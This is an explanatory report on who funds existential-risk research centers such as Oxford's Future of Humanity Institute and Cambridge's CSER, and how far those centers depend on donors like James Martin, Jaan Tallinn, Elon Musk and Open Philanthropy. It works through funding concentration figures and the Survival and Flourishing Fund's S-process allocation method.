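# Who pays for existential-risk research centers, and how far the centers depend on their donors

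## Which research centers are meant, and when does a donor's money become dependence?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2002 paper. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. A war that killed millions would not qualify if civilization could recover.

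Since 2005 a handful of small research centers, most of them inside universities, have made such risks a main subject. The first was hard to fund from the start. Academic funders like a clear discipline and a track record, and it had neither, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of the center's longtime researchers. A few individuals, companies, trusts and foundations supplied much of the centers' money instead.

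Many of the donors and staff share an commitment to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, usually on the ground that far more people may live in the future than are alive today. The work requires neither, since someone who cares only about people now living still has reason to want a pandemic prevented.

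### The five centers

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted nineteen years. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page. CSER then helped launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies AI in both the short and long term. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford studied the wider question of how to do the most good, impartially understood, with existential risk as one topic among several. Unlike the others, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that is not part of a university, and it gives grants as well as receiving them.

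| Center | Founded | Host | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | University of Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Active |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | None (independent US nonprofit) | Active |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | 2016 | University of Cambridge | Active |
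| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | University of Oxford | Closed end of July 2025 |

The two surviving university centers both sit within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which dates from 2023.

### Kinds of money

A restricted grant pays for a stated project or post. FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, had such a grant from the EU to study the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists what appears to be the same project, with four set areas: cognition, mood, performance in sport and life extension. Sandberg recalls that the team produced the promised "deliverables" while trying to protect some time for the questions it cared about more.

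An unrestricted grant leaves that choice to the center, which is why even a small one can matter a good deal. In April 2014 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI and was helping to start CSER, told Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at FHI, that FHI spent about £700,000 a year and held about £100,000 in reserves and general-purpose funds (Beckstead 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). At that rate of spending, the money would last roughly seven weeks, a period known as the center's runway. FHI had recently drawn down the reserve to keep two researchers whose grants had ended before new ones began.

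By 2017 FHI had £327,000 in reserve and was spending about £1m a year, so its runway was about four months. It then received a grant from Open Philanthropy and planned to put £1m of it into reserves, which would extend the runway to sixteen months. Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is a grantmaker that mainly directs the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the larger reserve would let FHI offer someone a job without making the offer conditional on a pending grant application, and promise current staff that their pay would continue through a gap in funding.

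Seed funding is a first, usually small gift that pays for setting up a center and applying for larger grants. Tallinn gave CSER £60,000 in seed funding, which covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, some travel, a website, workshops and a little administrative help while the founders applied for grants worth millions. The seed money could also help attract more funding, because one foundation that had expressed interest in CSER typically paid half the cost of a project, and the seed money could go toward the other half.

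An endowment is at the far end, since it is a capital sum that a center keeps invested to pay for future work. The entrepreneur Carl Feinberg gave CSER a multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called it "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". A long grant, unlike an endowment, runs out. According to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, CFI's core funding was £10m over ten years. If that period began at CFI's launch in October 2016, it ends in October 2026.

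### How a gift reaches a university center

A university research center is normally not a separate legal entity, so the donor gives to the university. When the Future of Life Institute recommended $1m to support CSER, it named the University of Cambridge as the recipient. Feinberg settled the terms of the professorship partly with Cambridge in America, which raises money for the university in the United States. The university has to accept the gift, and a faculty or department then has to open an account and approve the hiring.

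The host also charges for its services. In 2014 a year of a researcher's time cost FHI about £55,000 for salary, pension, insurance, rent and bare essentials, including an £8,000 university infrastructure charge. Travel, workshops and a share of administration brought the total to about £77,000. Oxford required research councils to pay a considerably higher full economic cost, but FHI could usually get this waived for posts that philanthropists funded. Donations therefore bought more research per pound than research council grants did, a difference that tables of income by source don't show.

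Getting a grant through a university can be slow. Sandberg counts 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A faculty can also stop a center from raising money at all, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did when it froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. A university center therefore depends on its host as well as its donors, because the host can block money that donors are willing to give.

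### Financial, intellectual and reputational dependence

A center depends on a donor if it could not keep its staff, its topics or its standing after that donor left, changed their mind or fell into disgrace. It can depend on a donor for one of these without depending on them for the others.

Financial dependence is the plainest case, as at FHI in 2014, when two large projects from industry and academic funders brought in more than 80 percent of its money. One was due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, with no guaranteed grant income after that. The project due to end first paid Bostrom's salary and the center's shared activities, such as visitors, conferences and outreach.

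A center is intellectually dependent when what it studies, or is willing to conclude, follows the funder's wishes. The degree of dependence need not match the size of the gift. The reinsurance company Amlin supplied about a fifth of FHI's listed income up to 2016, for work on whether insurers' shared catastrophe models create a systemic risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, whose fellowship a private donor paid for, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while institutional funders put "fairly substantial constraints" on other researchers. This is one manager's account, given to a colleague on the staff, but it suggests that institutional funders limited researchers' choices more than private donors did.

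A donor can also steer research without giving any instructions, if researchers avoid subjects that might annoy the donor. The best evidence comes from the neighboring field of foreign policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed people about it. They found that nearly all the think tanks took money from nuclear-weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and concluded that such funding had real effects on intellectual freedom. The parallel is imperfect because those funders had a direct stake in the answers, whereas donors to existential-risk centers more often share the center's beliefs. Shared beliefs make influence harder to detect, because a donor who agrees with a center may have changed its views or may have picked a center that already held them.

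Reputational dependence comes from association with a donor, and it can outlast financial dependence. An endowed chair, for example, depends little on its donor for money once the donor has paid the capital, but it still carries the donor's name. If that name became an embarrassment, the university would have to either keep it or remove it.

### Measuring concentration, with FHI as the example

Only financial dependence can readily be calculated. The simplest measure of funding concentration is the largest share, the fraction of income that comes from the biggest funder. It shows how much income the center would lose if that funder left, but not how the rest is divided among other donors. A center with one donor at 57 percent and another at 43 is in a different position from a center with one donor at 57 percent and forty-three at 1 percent each, but their largest share is the same.

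The sum of squared shares picks up the difference. Write each funder's share as a fraction, square it, and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single funder gives H = 1, and n equal funders give 1/n. The center with two donors scores 0.51 and the center with forty-four scores 0.33. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Its reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

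In a footnote Sandberg lists FHI's income for its first decade or so.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, initial funding and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 30% |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology program | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 27% |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 21% |
| One private donor, supplement to the technology program | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 5% |
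| A small number of other private donations | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |
| Total | | £4.385m | 100% |

The Oxford Martin School, a university body that funds interdisciplinary research, accounts for £2.5m of this, or 57 percent, the largest share. Amlin accounts for 21 percent and the private donors together for 22 percent. Sandberg rounds these shares to 60, 20 and 20. The sum of the squared shares, H, is 0.325 + 0.042 + 0.050, or about 0.42, equivalent to 2.4 equal funders. This slightly overstates the concentration because it treats all private donors as one person. If the £760,000 had come from many very small donors, H would be about 0.37, so the true figure lies between the two.

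By either measure, FHI depended heavily on one source. But the figures are less reliable than they look, partly because Sandberg's footnote omits some funding. It leaves out the EU money for ENHANCE, a project the main text describes without giving an amount. It also leaves out two 2015 awards whose amounts the main text does give: $1.8m from FLI to FHI researchers, and €2m from the European Research Council, which the Oxford Martin School announced that August in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). At mid-2015 exchange rates, the two awards total roughly £2.6m. Adding them in full would cut the Martin School's share from 57 to about 36 percent and H from 0.42 to about 0.23.

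Adding them in full would probably be wrong too, because an award is not income in the year a funder announces it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* shows that the European project was still running in March 2021, so FHI must have spent much of that grant after the ledger ends.

Totals over a decade also make a center that changes donors look less dependent than it was. A center funded entirely by one donor for five years and entirely by another for the next five would score 0.5 over the decade, even though it scored 1 in every year.

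Funders are harder to count when money passes through intermediaries. In July 2015 FHI and CSER won a joint £1m grant from FLI, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The grant could be recorded under FLI or under the two donors behind it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 description of FHI lists FLI among the "other current funders", less than two years after Open Philanthropy had helped pay for an FLI grant to FHI. Counting the two as wholly separate sources makes FHI's funding look more diverse than it was. The Martin School raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since FHI's initial money came through it from one man, the technology author James Martin. FHI's early funding looks very different depending on whether that money is classed as "university"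 or "individual donor".

Sandberg's list of funding has no line for academic grants, which appears to contradict Open Philanthropy's statement in March 2017 that such grants made up most of FHI's funding. Part of the explanation is that people classified the funders differently. The two large projects of 2014 were almost certainly the Martin School's technology program and the Amlin collaboration. If so, Ó hÉigeartaigh was counting Martin School money as academic when he spoke of "industry and academic funders".

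The rest of the difference is due to timing, since Sandberg adds up more than ten years of funding, while Open Philanthropy described a single moment at the end of that period. The Martin School's support had lasted until 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), and Amlin's until 2016. Neither is among the current funders that Open Philanthropy named in 2017, which were FLI, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. FHI had kept applying for academic grants to keep its funding sources diverse, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. The funders who provided more than three quarters of the money in the ledger were no longer supporting FHI by 2017, so the 57 percent figure doesn't show which funder's departure would have hurt it that year.

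## What did individual technologists pay for, and what say did they keep?

The Oxford Martin School money that supported FHI through its first decade came originally from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70m, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who also grew rich from technology, later gave the centers smaller sums. The amount each man gave is a poor guide to how much say he kept.

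### Martin's gift to Oxford

Bostrom knew Martin slightly when he heard, through the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to pay for research on the future. Bostrom then made the case for his own subjects to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner for big donors, though Ough warns that the details are hazy after twenty years. A small part of Martin's gift went to the new institute, enough to employ a few people for three years.

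FHI's founding grant, including later extensions, came to £1.3m by 2012, less than 2 percent of what Martin gave Oxford. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Sandberg quotes a complaint from the time that, without enough private money, "we have to chase academic funding pots".

Martin's influence on FHI was mostly personal. He spoke up for the institute when he visited Oxford and took a special interest in its research. He saw the present century as a "make or break century" with many interwoven challenges, a view that suited an institute studying threats to civilization. Bostrom had published on existential risk in 2002, three years before the gift, so he can't have got the idea from Martin's funding, and Martin seems to have found someone who already agreed with him.

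The university held formal authority. The Martin School gave FHI the job of looking out for long-term, overarching issues, while its other institutes took more specific topics. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School also pressed researchers to answer the "so what?" question of how their findings could change the world. The School made this demand, with no visible sign that it came from Martin. FHI benefited from it because the School helped pay for policy outreach.

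The School continued to fund FHI after Martin died in 2013. A donor who has given capital to a university can't easily withdraw it from one institute, so FHI's income depended on the School's continued goodwill rather than Martin's. When he died, FHI also lost an advocate whom Oxford had good reason to listen to.

### Tallinn as founder and director

After Skype, Tallinn invested in other technology companies. Jeremy Kahn's *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) cites an estimate that Tallinn was worth $900m in 2019. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and donated some of it without selling it first, because capital gains tax would have left him less to give. How much he can give therefore depends on cryptocurrency prices. Kahn also calls him a prominent donor to FHI, but Sandberg's ledger groups the private donors together and doesn't show how much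 Tallinn gave.

Tallinn gave CSER £60,000 of seed money and, as one of its three founders, helped decide what the center was for, a role Martin never had at FHI. The founders announced the center in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, and Ó hÉigeartaigh then managed its first activities under the guidance of all three. According to CSER, its first large grant application, to the European Research Council for "A New Science of Existential Risk", ranked highly but failed in the final round. Two more private sponsors then added to Tallinn's gift to keep the workshops and grant-writing going.

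If Tallinn had backed out in 2013, there might have been no center to apply for grants. The center depended on him only for a short time, since other donors soon joined him. He kept his standing as a co-founder after that.

Tallinn has a more formal role at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), where he has been on the board from the start. FLI's *Finances* page describes him as a past donor and one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four. The board's duties include making sure that FLI's policy positions fit its mission. The page adds that "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions." The word "other" implies that Tallinn does influence them, though he does so as a director and can be outvoted.

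FLI's largest donor by far, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, has no role in its decisions, so ranking FLI's donors by the size of their gifts would not give their order of influence.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

Since 2019, Tallinn has given on a much larger scale through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund". It organizes applications and evaluations, and donors use the results to decide where to give. SFF started with about $2m from Tallinn, granted through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research in this field. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method for allocating money, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation").

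The process goes roughly as follows.

1. Organizations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a Speculation Grant, a quick award that trusted individuals approve. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses those individuals, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, study the applications. For each applicant they enter a marginal utility function, which is a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve normally slopes down, because a group spends its first money on what it needs most.
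3. The evaluators discuss the applications with one another and adjust their curves.
4. The donor enters a curve for each evaluator, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct each further dollar.
5. A program simulates the spending. It gives the next slice of money to the evaluator whom the donor currently values most, and that evaluator's curves determine which applicant receives it. The program then moves along the curves and repeats the step.
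6. The donor looks at the result and settles the final amounts.

An example shows how the two sets of curves interact. Suppose a donor has $500,000 to give in slices of $100,000, and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, are assessing two research centers, X and Y, that are applying for the money.

| Value of each successive $100,000 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, for center X | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
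| Ana, for center Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, for center X | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, for center Y | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor, for letting Ana decide | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Donor, for letting Ben decide | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana directs the first slice because the donor's figure for her is 10, above the 9 for Ben, and she sends it to X. The donor's figure for Ana then drops to 8, so Ben directs the second slice and sends it to Y. Ana directs the third and fourth slices and sends both to X. The donor's figure for her is now 4, below the 5 for Ben, so Ben directs the fifth slice and sends it to Y. X ends up with $300,000 and Y with $200,000.

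Ana thought little of Y, but it still got $200,000 because Ben was keen on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this outcome. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the method generally favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that everyone likes. An unusual center therefore needs strong support from only one evaluator, provided that the donor trusts that evaluator.

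That condition gives the donor considerable power. Suppose the donor trusts Ben less and enters 3, 1 and 0 for him instead of 9, 5 and 1. Ana now directs the first four slices, all to X, and Ben directs only the fifth, so X receives $400,000 and Y $100,000. The donor has moved $100,000 from Y to X without expressing an opinion about either center.

### How much of the decision Tallinn gives away

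The 2025 round had six evaluators on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with AI and concentrated authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with AI and people who lack power. The fund had expected each of the smaller tracks to direct between $2m and $4m, but the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99m and the Fairness Track's $1.8m. The fund doesn't explain the difference, but under the S-process three evaluators can direct $14m only if the donor's own inputs allow it.

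Tallinn may also make grants that the evaluators did not endorse, and he may talk to them while they work. He publishes his philanthropic priorities beforehand as guidance, but evaluators may depart from them. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, lists among those priorities liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, and more constructive projects such as AI tools that assist human intelligence.

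Oliver Habryka, who helped design the process and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, regards the donor's final say as a strength. In Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), he explained that a donor can see what another $1m would buy before committing it, and can cut the sum or pull out if the evaluators' reasoning looks poor. The donor can also check whether evaluators are gaming the process. In the example above, Ana might rate Y low because she expects Ben to fund it anyway, leaving more of her share for X.

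The same feature is a risk for a center that needs the money, because the center can persuade every evaluator and still get nothing if the donor changes their mind at the end. Each S-process grant is also decided for one round only, and past success doesn't guarantee a grant in the next.

Habryka complained that the fund's managers have been too risk-averse and opinionated about which grants they allow. He said that in 2026 they blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations, after leading about 25 groups to expect money through the usual process. He guessed that the delayed grants totaled between $3m and $10m. Habryka isn't neutral, since Lightcone is a large recipient of the fund's money and he is starting a rival platform that uses the same method, with some of its first money from Tallinn. But if he is right about the blocked grants, the people who administer a donor's money can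 matter to a center as much as the donor does.

Some of Tallinn's money for the fund doesn't go through the S-process simulation. In 2024 the fund added an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without asking for applications. Its listed grants for that year total about $16.6m, including $4m to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The S-process rounds that year came to about $24m, so the committee gave out roughly 40% of the combined total.

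### What the fund paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds have grown about thirtyfold since 2019. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the figures up to 2024, several of which combine two rounds from the same year.

| Year | S-process rounds, total |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $34.9m |
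| 2026 (main round only) | $63.6m |

These add up to about $210m. The 2023 figure includes $9.6m that a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, organized and that Tallinn asked the fund to count. The last two figures are what the fund expects to pay out, and some of that money may never be paid. In 2025 about $9.7m was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for instance, chose to receive 25 cents for every dollar it raises from others, so it would have to raise almost $2.8m to collect its full pledge of $696,000.

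The 2026 round was also the first that Tallinn funded alongside another very large donor. The fund's list of grants shows about $34m from Tallinn, including $9m in matching pledges, and about $29m from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz joined Tallinn on about 70 of the roughly 115 grants. A group with money from both men is less financially dependent than a group with one backer, but both donors relied on the same evaluation process, so the group could lose both gifts after one poor review.

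The fund doesn't publish AI's share, but its lists of recipients allow an estimate. In 2025, groups that clearly work on something other than AI received about 9 percent of the money, much of which went to SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work against engineered pandemics. In 2026 the figure was about 8 percent, with a larger part going to life-extension research. So AI's share was at most a little over 90 percent in each year. It may have been somewhat lower, because some recipients, such as the forecasting site Metaculus, cover AI among many other subjects.

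The fund has begun to widen its scope, planning separate 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each was to have its own evaluators and $2m to $4m of Tallinn's money, and the fund expected to announce the results by the end of November. Even at $4m each, the three rounds together would total less than a fifth of the main round.

None of the five centers is named among the recipients for 2025 or 2026, but their people and offshoots are. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021, was due up to $756,000 from the 2025 round. In 2024 the fund recommended $280,000 for a Cambridge program called AI: Futures and Responsibility. FLI was a donor, putting about $1.5m into a 2023 round and $1m into a 2024 round on security hardware for AI chips.

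Some evaluators have also worked at the kind of organization being funded. Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly of FHI and CSER, was a Main Track evaluator in 2025. So were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that warns of extinction from AI. Their institute was due $1.6m from that round, though only $46,000 came from the Main Track and the rest from the Freedom Track. These overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, and people who know the work are likely to judge it better than outsiders would. But the overlaps also mean that the evaluators bring fewer independent viewpoints than their number suggests.

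Other donors can at least use the evaluators' recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommended funding beyond what Tallinn chose to give, so that applicants he did not fully fund might find other donors.

### Musk's grant competition

Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10m for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. FLI calls this the seed funding for the first academic grant program in AI safety.

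FLI invited proposals from researchers anywhere and had outside experts review them confidentially, much as a government science agency would. That July it announced that 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications, would share about $7m. Open Philanthropy had added to Musk's money. Musk had chosen the subject, so a center could not get money from the program to study pandemics or nuclear war. FLI and its reviewers chose which projects to fund within that subject.

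FHI researchers won $1.8m in this first round. Press reports that Musk gave FHI £1m almost certainly refer to part of the same money, the joint grant that FHI and CSER won that July, so adding the two figures would count most of the money twice. At the exchange rate of the time, £1m was about $1.56m, which leaves some $240,000 of the $1.8m for other FHI projects.

The grant expanded work that FHI was already doing. The institute had hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom's book had caught Musk's attention. By the time the money came, FHI had influenced Musk at least as much as he had influenced it.

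The three men's arrangements differ most in what the donor could still do once the first money had gone out.

| Gift | Who chose the recipients | What the donor could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Martin to Oxford, 2005 | The university and the Martin School | Argue for FHI in person |
| Tallinn to CSER, seed money | Tallinn, as one of three founders | Help guide the center |
| Tallinn to FLI | Not applicable: a gift to FLI itself | Vote as one of five directors |
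| Tallinn through SFF | Evaluators, then Tallinn | Change or end his giving in any round |
| Musk to FLI, 2015 | FLI and outside reviewers | Decide whether to give again |

Tallinn kept the most say, in two contrasting ways. He had a position at CSER and FLI that did not depend on further gifts, so either center could lose his money and still have his advice. He has no seat at the organizations he supports through the fund, but they must satisfy his process again each time they want money. The second arrangement leaves a center freer from day to day but less certain of its future. Musk's competition went further in both respects, since FHI had no claim on him once the grant ran out.

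It is harder to say whether Musk gave again. Ough and Kahn both call him a donor to FHI, but neither describes a gift separate from the 2015 competition, and there is no sign of a later gift to GPI or the Cambridge centers. But in March 2023 Reuters reported, from the European Union's register of lobbyists, that the Musk Foundation was FLI's main funder, which suggests that he kept supporting FLI after the competition. FLI now refuses money from AI companies and names Musk's SpaceXAI among them. Its published rule covers companies, and it is unclear whether FLI would accept another gift from Musk himself.

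## How did one foundation become the largest funder?

In 2018 FHI won a grant worth up to three times the total income Sandberg lists for the institute's first decade. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the money on the advice of Open Philanthropy's staff.

The couple's foundation is Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that when they began giving seriously, most people advised them to follow their passions, which didn't get them far. Rather than hire staff for the foundation, they started a project with the charity evaluator GiveWell that other wealthy donors could also use. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Other donors were slow to arrive. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for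 Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). By September 2026 it had given away $7bn, most of it the couple's money, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

### Who approves a grant

In the early years, a grant needed the approval of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director. In 2017 Open Philanthropy set out how far the two would defer to its program officers, who each specialize in one subject. Under what it called the 50/40/10 rule, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least 50% of the money an officer recommended granting. Up to 40% could go to grants that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The officer could give the last 10% after only basic checks.

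Today an investigator at Coefficient Giving usually finds a possible recipient, writes a short case for senior colleagues and, if they agree, spends one to three months looking into it. Managers and senior leaders then decide, often within two weeks. Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process* describes one more step, in which a legally separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does its own checks and pays. Formally, that body makes the final decision, but it has paid more than 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient's leaders approved, and in most of the exceptions the recipient asked to cancel or postpone.

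Moskovitz and Tuna also help govern the organization that advises them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of the staff work for two entities, each with a four-member board. Tuna chairs both boards and Moskovitz sits on both, so the couple hold half the seats on each.

### The grants to FHI

Open Philanthropy first supported FHI in 2016, with a grant to hire Piers Millett to research biosecurity. In March 2017 it gave another £1,620,452. Of this, £1m was for reserves, because academic grants were "lumpy and hard to predict", and the rest was for junior staff. Nick Beckstead, who had been a research fellow at FHI three years earlier, investigated the grant.

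Beckstead's case rested heavily on Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he thought the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. The staff's breadth also impressed him, and he liked their sympathy with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy valued FHI's technical work with Google DeepMind and knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about advanced AI.

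The foundation also published its doubts about funding FHI. FHI had little experience of policy work, and its limited skill in machine learning and biotechnology might hurt its credibility. Junior researchers got little guidance from senior staff. Most awkwardly, extra money might bring much less than a proportional gain, because much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who spent little time guiding junior staff.

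Sixteen months later Open Philanthropy recommended more than eight times as much. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years. Good Ventures lists £13,328,434, which is closer to the £13.3m that Oxford announced, and a later revision probably explains the difference. The Oxford Martin School's version of the announcement called the gift the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. About £6m came up front.

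That first £6m alone was more than the £4.4m on Sandberg's list. The list omits two 2015 awards worth roughly £2.6m, but the full grant would be nearly twice the total even with those added. FHI had been spending about £1m a year, and the grant would provide up to £4.5m a year. If FHI's other income had stayed near £1m a year, Open Philanthropy would have supplied about 82 percent of FHI's money with the full grant, or two-thirds with only the £6m. Both shares are larger than the 57 percent that the Martin School supplied on Sandberg's list.

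The largest parts of the award paid for biosecurity researchers, FHI's work on AI governance, and a training program under Owen Cotton-Barratt. These closely match the weaknesses Open Philanthropy had listed in 2017. However, FHI may well have proposed all three, and the 2017 grant had already helped pay for the AI governance work. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25m of the award, and the rest depended on hiring, which Oxford had by then frozen.

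Smaller grants paid for people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020. The foundation's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records another £1,298,023 for hiring research scholars that May, and the scholars' program received $3,121,861 more in 2021. Other funding included $400,000 for administration and $30,000 for a survey of economists. Grants from 2017 on total about $20m, counting only the committed part of the 2018 award.

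### The grants to GPI, CSER and FLI

GPI received almost as much as FHI, in more equal installments. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, the first grant was to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

| Date | Amount | In dollars | Paid through |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 over five years | $3.11m | Americans for Oxford |
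| 2020 | $3,298,715 | $3.30m | University of Oxford |
| 2021 | £2,391,333 over four years | $3.33m | University of Oxford |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | $2.51m | Effective Ventures Foundation |
| After February 2023 | £2,395,000 | $3.08m | Effective Ventures Foundation and University of Oxford |

These grants add up to $15.3m, and GPI received another in August 2022. Open Philanthropy said the last two grants in the table were for operating costs.

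Effective Ventures, a charity that has housed several effective altruism projects, also handled FHI's $400,000 for administration. Paying a charity kept that money out of the university's accounts, which may have been part of the appeal. According to Coefficient Giving, the median wait between approval and payment in 2024 was 76 days for universities outside the United States and 40 days for other foreign nonprofits. These figures exclude the time a university then takes to release the money to one of its centers.

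Open Philanthropy's best-documented support for FLI is its contribution, alongside Musk's, to the 2015 grant competition. CSER benefited indirectly by sharing one of the competition's grants with FHI. Open Philanthropy later cited the competition as an example of funding something conspicuously missing from a field, which here was a dedicated round of academic grants.

### What the public can see

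For the 2017 FHI grant, Open Philanthropy published the budget, the other funders, its reasons and doubts, and a list of questions to ask later, such as whether FHI had won grants elsewhere. For the 2018 grant, which was eight times larger, it published a few short paragraphs with no reservations. In 2020 it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount through "aggregated judgments". In 2023 it published only three sentences about a £2m grant to GPI.

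In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would no longer write in detail about every grant, but would be more likely to do so for large ones. The 2018 award was very large by the centers' standards, so its short write-up seems inconsistent with that policy. FHI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's accounts of their grants before publication, which may have led it to express its doubts more gently.

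Coefficient Giving has published less since it changed its name in November 2025. It said its old practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert "didn't scale well". Each fund now keeps its own list of grants in place of one central database. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the lists cover the vast majority of grants, with rare exceptions for safety, privacy or political sensitivity. But in mid-2025 it ended its practice of writing a short summary for most grants, so outsiders can still add up the money but can seldom learn why a center got it.

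The new name also marked an effort to attract other donors, who can now pay into a fund for one cause. Coefficient directed more than $1bn in 2025, of which over $200m, or about a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given mostly to global health, so Moskovitz and Tuna probably still provided well over four-fifths of what Coefficient gave to existential-risk work.

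### How much of the field depends on one donor

In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had just been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He added that groups that could get its money often received 80 percent of their funding from it. He gave no tally to support the 80 percent figure, which seems to be a rule of thumb from someone who knew the field well.

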